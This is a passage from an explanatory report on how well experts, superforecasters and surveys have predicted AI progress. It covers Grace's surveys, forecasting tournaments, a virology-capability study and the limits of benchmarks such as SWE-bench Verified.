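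Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, but nothing suggests that the new group was less expert. They also improved on two important forecasts, moving the date for AI to prove publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, and the date for it to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027.

### The date for high-level machine intelligence

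The survey's best-known forecast, of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, can't be checked yet. Grace's team defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labour, the point when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
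|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. With only three surveys the pattern is uncertain, but it looks more like a sudden change after years of little movement than the gradual escalation Grace described in her reply to Yudkowsky. The 2023 survey's expansion from two publication venues to six does not explain the shift, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. Forecasts for the 32 older milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

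The forecast dates depend heavily on wording. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 forecasts for these two milestones were about 70 years apart. Each question went to a different, randomly chosen group, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. People answering the occupation question had just considered four particular jobs and tried to name one of the last that machines would take over, which may have made full automation seem further off.

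Researchers' forecasts for the same event differed greatly depending on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Levermore noticed the same effect in the 2016 forecasts of when AI would write a hit song. The median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of writing one within ten years when asked for a date, but 27.5% when asked for the probability at ten years. Combining the answers adds more uncertainty, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Different analyses of the 2016 responses put high-level machine intelligence at 2056, 2057, 2058 or 2061.

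The change between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording stayed the same. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Such surveys can show that researchers have changed their minds, but anyone planning around a date has reason to be wary when the number of years doubles depending on how the question is asked.

The 2023 survey added new milestones, including solving a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years after the survey. It may not meet the milestone, since a mathematician worked on it with Claude, but it makes the expected order look doubtful. Grace ran the survey a fourth time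 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

### Following the same people

Two surveys can differ because different people answered or because people changed their minds. To try to separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to all 352 respondents from 2016, and could match 49 people's forecasts for high-level machine intelligence across both years. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant, so their opinions may not have changed. The result gives no sign that three more years of AI progress had persuaded these researchers to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

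Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of 296 researchers, who expected machines to reach human level by 2060, close to the 2058 that the same method gave for the 2016 survey. But the new survey set an easier target, which was doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. The similar date therefore suggests that, if anything, these researchers expected slightly slower progress than those surveyed in 2016.

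On nearer milestones, the 2019 researchers moved in the other direction, expecting 13 of 18 sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They did so even though Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would publicly achieve the milestones, which is a stricter test than feasibility. The date for a bestselling novel, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. The Atari milestone offers a small check on whether the later forecasts were better. The 2016 respondents expected it in late 2033 and the 2019 respondents in 2024. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind announced it, about half a year after the second group answered. The 2019 forecast was much closer, but still four years too late.

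### What a field believes and what one researcher knows

Surveys are a good way to find out how much experts disagree. In a 2016 survey, respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had done so in North America expected it in 74 years. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's date, so an official who relied only on the most distinguished researchers would have got about the same forecast as from the whole group.

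Researchers may not know what their colleagues think. In the NLP Community Metasurvey (2022), Michael and colleagues put disputed statements to people who study how computers process language, and 327 of a target group of 6,323 took part. Grace and colleagues cite its finding that 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues also asked participants to predict how their colleagues would answer, and found large errors. Such errors matter in Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, where people take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. A researcher who plays down a result because "the field" is unimpressed may be wrong about the field, and publishing an anonymous survey can correct that mistake.

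It is much harder to learn from these surveys whether any individual is a good forecaster, because respondents put in little effort. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave an estimated time of 15 minutes in its instructions and asked for "current best guesses". In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. About 200 people gave logically impossible answers, in which a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one, and Grace's team discarded them. The median of many careless answers can still be informative, because individual errors partly cancel out, but it is little evidence of how well a researcher could forecast with a week, good data and a reason to care about being right.

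Each respondent in 2023 also saw only four of the 39 milestones, and most took part only once. Even a perfect record on four related questions could easily be luck. Identifying good individual forecasters requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly and scoring their answers, as forecasting tournaments do and as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is beginning to do. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no expert can have a track record on it. Good forecasts of milestones may not be a substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in the 2019 survey between how soon researchers expected the milestones and how soon they expected human-level machine intelligence.

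## Forecasting tournaments: experts, superforecasters and the public compared

Participants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities on questions that someone can later check, and they usually earn money for accuracy. This gives them more reason to think hard than people filling in a 12-minute survey. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started an early tournament about AI benchmarks in August 2021.

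### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Steinhardt's group posted its questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice options, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested how well AI could recognise what happens in videos and identify images altered to fool it.

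| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Participants gave a full probability distribution for each score. The results for MATH and MMLU were above the range to which they had given a 90% chance. The best MATH score when they made their forecasts was 6.9%, and they had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. But they overestimated progress on altered images.

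Low pay and software limits may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prize money came to only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, whose software didn't have that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a score AI reached in 2022.

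Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on MATH on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the MATH forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. Their prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 had seemed "wild" at the time, and at least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, but nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions. In July 2022 Steinhardt therefore published forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for the following June.

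Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that those forecasts did well. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

Hypermind's second MMLU error is good evidence for the bottleneck claim, because an expert, Steinhardt, had interpreted public evidence better than the forecasters had. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that this looked too low, because combining two existing systems, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. The forecasters had about another month to revise, but their final forecast was still much too low.

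Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the MATH forecast. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed did happen, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. An OpenAI method scored about 10 points higher on MATH but did not count because it used training data that the contest's rules excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been slightly too low instead of slightly too high.

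Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but this evidence is thin. The first year's "expert forecasts" were Steinhardt's impressions from hallway conversations, while the second year's were written probabilities, some with a little money at stake. Steinhardt thinks the extra effort put into the second year's forecasts may explain much of the improvement. A researcher's casual remark that some result is decades away may therefore be a poor guide to what they would predict after working it out.

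### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger and ran from June to October. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups accepted.

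The tournament had four stages, moving participants from working alone to debating in mixed teams. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted their own forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast well.

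Only a minority of the experts worked on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Only nine AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY, the only benchmark among them that was not in Steinhardt's contest, tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

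| AI outcome | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each probability is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

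The teams' written explanations suggest why people who had read the same arguments still disagreed. In one team, some members projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others took what the team called "the long view", noting that people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Starting from how often something has happened before is a standard forecasting technique that works well when the future resembles the past, but here it led people to give too little weight to a recent change. Members of another team also underestimated progress, even though the team wrote that most of them "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

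Participants also seem to have underestimated the growth in spending that was driving progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch AI put the cost of the most expensive training run at $60 million, the same as the experts' median, while the superforecasters' median was $35 million. But both groups expected spending to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI did. Superforecasters expected growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91.4%. Forecasters who expected so little growth in spending would naturally be surprised by what the resulting models could do.

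Forecasters also differed in their access to private information. One participant in both this tournament and the Hypermind contest later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Other participants could not have made up for this just by judging published results better.

### Why the experts' advantage disappeared overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

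This is compatible with the experts' clear lead on AI, because AI made up a small part of the total. Their average advantage of about 0.24 on the four AI outcomes, spread over 38 questions, becomes 0.025. Superforecasters could cancel it by doing about 0.03 better on each of the other 34. (The institute used standardised scores, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on some climate technology questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

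In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. AI experts may have understood language models better, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from technologies they follow closely, and AI happened to advance quickly. The four AI outcomes can't distinguish between these explanations, since experts would do better on all four under either one.

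The institute also surveyed educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This gap is about ten times the largest gap between groups of participants, so people with either technical knowledge or a forecasting record forecast much better than the public, with little difference between the two. Part of the gap may be due to effort, because the public sample did not take part in the tournament's months of debate. The comparison covers all subjects, so it does not show how far behind the public was on AI.

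Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. This is only weak support for Tetlock's view that expert knowledge adds little to a simple rule, because most of the questions favoured such rules. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH, where the best score rose from 7% to 50% in one day. A fair test of whether AI experts can beat trend extrapolation would need to score the AI questions separately, and four related outcomes would be too few.

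### What combining forecasts can and cannot correct

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other did. The combined forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation.

Combining forecasts reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose everyone's forecast of a benchmark score is 10 points too low on average, and each person also has an independent random error of typically 20 points. One person's expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Averaging 25 people's forecasts shrinks the random part from 400 to 400/25 = 16 but leaves the shared part at 100, so the total falls to 116. The median works in a similar way and is less affected by a few extreme answers.

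Adding more forecasters does not remove the error they share. Hypermind's combined forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2022 drew on dozens of people and was still almost 38 points too low. Combining forecasts therefore helps most when people err in different directions, and much less when the whole group has misjudged how fast a technology is moving.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament aimed partly to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well also agree about the distant future. Agreement would be a reason to trust their views on whether AI might destroy humanity. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100, while superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

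The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions about the period up to 2025 and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and a participant could have scored well by being right about nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

The disagreement about extinction also has causes that short-run questions don't test. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the dispute would remain even if the two groups agreed completely on when AGI would arrive. The teams also disagreed about whether an advanced AI would have any reason to harm people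 and whether it could overcome the practical difficulties of doing so.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so near-term results can't do much to show whether they are right. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

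For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used a substitute for accuracy called reciprocal scoring. Participants scored well if they accurately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Superforecasters did better at this, and in both groups high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

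This does not establish that the lower estimates are more accurate. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were ahead only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and many of them may know each other from earlier tournaments. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. The later finding that short-run accuracy was unrelated to risk estimates gives no further reason to favour the low ones.

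### A virology threshold already crossed

Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI can do now. For a separate study on biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

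Participants predicted, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in complicated laboratory experiments. Most did not expect this until after 2030. But tests by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

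This error of more than five years in the date came largely from misjudging how good AI already was, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024. An expert with an excellent model of future progress could still have been years out because of a wrong estimate of current capabilities.

The error lowered the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, but said this would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top team early in 2026. The experts thought such an AI was years away, so their main estimate was a fifth of the one they gave for conditions close to what actually happened. The superforecasters' estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Either group may still have judged the real danger correctly, since a system can do well on a written test without being much help in a laboratory.

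A later trial directly tested how access to AI affected people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen both the results and one another's forecasts, which had not happened after months of argument in the 2022 tournament.

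### How much technical expertise helped

The four AI outcomes from 2022 favour the experts, but how strongly depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the experts gave all four together a chance of about 0.2% and the superforecasters about 0.003%, a ratio of 65 to 1. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI would then be more than 98% confident in the experts. If instead the pace of language models determined all four, so that any world with an olympiad gold medal would also have had the three benchmark scores, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%. That ratio is less than 4 to 1, and the same person would be about 79% confident in the experts. The second figure is probably closer to the right level of confidence, because better language models drove all four results.

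Experts may have done better partly because they heard about new results sooner. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. AI experts gave much higher forecasts, and Steinhardt suggests that they may simply have known about Minerva, whose results appeared close to the deadline. If so, a good summary of recent results would have helped superforecasters as much as technical training. The Metaculus crowd's strong performance also suggests that people who follow AI closely can match a professional researcher.

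But news can't explain the whole difference. By October the superforecasters had spent months in the tournament, including in teams with experts, and at least one participant had cited Minerva's score as a warning against underestimating progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts but still assigned the eventual MATH score less than half the probability that the experts did. They had the evidence but gave it less weight, as we would expect if the bottleneck claim is right.

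Forecasters also needed to know about AI, not just the subject it was being tested on. Virologists know which laboratory problems are hard for them, but Moravec's paradox suggests that this is little help in predicting which ones are hard for a language model. Biologists and superforecasters both predicted that AI would reach the virology threshold years later than it did. The study did not include a comparable group of AI researchers, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

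Forecasts since then have been uneven in accuracy. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in AI Digest's survey about 2025 was close on four benchmarks and 20 points too low on a fifth. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that a time-horizon forecast from January already looked too conservative in early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel will provide more forecasts to score against outcomes over its three years.

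Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording how accurate each type of forecaster is. Asking more often would help only if the questions did not all depend on the same advance. The 2022 tournament's next results are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, but only five AI experts answered.

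## What benchmark scores tell forecasters, and what they leave out

Forecasting tournaments rely on benchmark scores because anyone can check them. But a forecaster can predict a score exactly and still misjudge what AI can do, since the score also depends on how people built and ran the test. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test on which OpenAI's o3 scored well in December 2024, is a good example because several groups have examined it closely.

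### How a benchmark score is made

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 software projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a person fixed it. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model has not seen. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The model must pass every test to get credit for a problem, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

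These problems cover only a small part of what programmers do. METR studied 95 of them for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can design a large program or work out what a customer wants.

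A benchmark score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI can complete long tasks on a computer. In one run, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% with credit for partly finished tasks, but 31.4% when only finished tasks counted, according to Steel's *OSWorld 2*. Someone who compares one company's partial-credit score with another's strict score could mistake a difference in scoring rules for a large improvement in ability.

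Scores also rise when a model gets more attempts. o3's impressive score of about 72% on SWE-bench Verified was for the best of five attempts, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. They refused to count it because programmers repairing real software have no hidden tests to identify which attempt worked. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five.

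Outsiders often don't know under what conditions a company tested its model. OpenAI announced o3 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, recorded a highest score of about 18.7% for o3. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI had published two very different scores each for o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The higher scores might have come from more computing power, extra tools or a vote among many answers.

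Test answers can also leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its problems and solutions are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three leading models, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human-written fix, including its line numbers. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data, so a rising score may partly reflect memorization.

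Faulty questions should limit how high a score can go. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix using another name would fail. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which suggests a ceiling of around 84% for a model that neither guesses nor remembers the missing details. But gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* implies a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. Either many of the flawed problems were solvable, or models are passing some of them because they have seen the answers.

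OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon a benchmark that Anthropic's models had usually led. But it published examples of both the flaws and the leaks, and METR's study of the same benchmark, described below, gives an independent reason for caution.

Many other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12% of the benchmarks, researchers took all the tasks from whatever data were easiest to get, and in another 27% they took some of the tasks from such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of problems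 borrowed from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These matter most when a benchmark is small. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from hacking contests. A model that solves 32 of 39 scores 82%, but if those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The review's own measurements are also imprecise, because specialists who read the same paper agreed only moderately about it. A benchmark may still be valid if its paper doesn't argue for its validity, but readers then have to work out for themselves what the score is evidence of.

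### How well forecasters predicted the scores for 2025

At the end of 2024, Binksmith and colleagues asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025, in a survey for AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The 421 respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the 2047 forecast in Grace's 2023 survey of researchers.

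| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

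On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a model starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast was off by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 40. Respondents also had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. The ranges they gave an 80% chance of containing the outcome did so between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

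This is a much better record than Hypermind's forecasters had on MATH in 2022, but it comes from one year in which all five scores depended on the same general progress. The two closest forecasts were also partly lucky. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts from both periods. The RE-Bench outcome was based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, two other leading models that might have scored higher and made the forecast too low.

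The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

But respondents also had an outdated starting score. Binksmith and colleagues told them that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from the correct starting score would have given 72% and halved the error. Eight forecasters who answered the same question for Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* predicted 70.3%. About half the Cybench error may therefore reflect missing information, which better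 judgement could not have corrected.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as did *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI found the survey's error puzzling because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit offers an explanation, since its findings suggest a ceiling below the survey's forecast of 88%. Anyone who extrapolated from o3's 72% also started too high, because the best single-attempt score in December 2024 was about 62%. These forecasters may have been wrong about the test rather than about AI's programming ability.

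### Revenue, biological risk and public concern

Respondents had more trouble predicting the effects of AI. Their median forecast was that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times 12) would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges included that figure, the lowest share for any question.

Another outdated starting point explains part of this error. Binksmith and colleagues gave a combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of that year at $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.4 times. Starting from $6.4 billion, the same growth would have produced about $22 billion, still well short of the outcome. Customers spent far more than respondents had predicted, even though most respondents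 expected AI to advance quickly.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In a review published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described those forecasts as "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual belief is the opposite, that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

The survey's median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Under the original definition, a model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give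 meaningful help to non-experts, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 could. The mistake resembles that of the biologists and superforecasters who thought AI was years away from matching top virologists on a written test.

One outcome that people thought 30% likely is little evidence of poor judgement, though, and the outcome itself is debatable. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that they could no longer settle the question. After the year ended, Epoch AI counted it as a yes. Respondents did better on hacking and on AI's ability to act autonomously. They gave chances of 60% and 65% that OpenAI would raise those ratings from low to medium, and it raised both.

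Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some respondents with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a major public issue within the year.

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on these questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Benchmarks give forecasters a long series of comparable numbers, whereas a company's risk rating rarely changes and depends on the company's decision. If scarce data is the main reason, collecting better data on AI's effects would improve forecasts more than finding better judges of benchmark scores.

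### Why people who disagree about the future predict similar scores

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but if the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

This makes sense if much of the dispute is about what scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work. A central difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress towards human-level AI. Two people can therefore both correctly predict a score of 80% on SWE-bench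 Verified, yet one will think AI is close to replacing programmers and the other that it has become good at small repairs.

The groups did not fully agree, and those who expected high-level machine intelligence earlier tended to predict higher scores, for instance on FrontierMath. The survey also included few people as sceptical as Erdil, since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. It mostly compared people who expected it very soon with people who expected it fairly soon, so it can't show how well a committed sceptic would have predicted the scores.

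Respondents to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were roughly right about benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so this accuracy doesn't favor 2030 over a later date, and it can't settle disagreements about what the scores imply.

### What happens when people check the work

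People can find out what a score means by examining work that has passed the automated tests. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to use.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects require, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task across the 18 tasks, so the AI may have done much of the work even though its code wasn't finished. But the sample was tiny, the reviewers did not work on the two projects, and both projects have stricter standards than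 most software.

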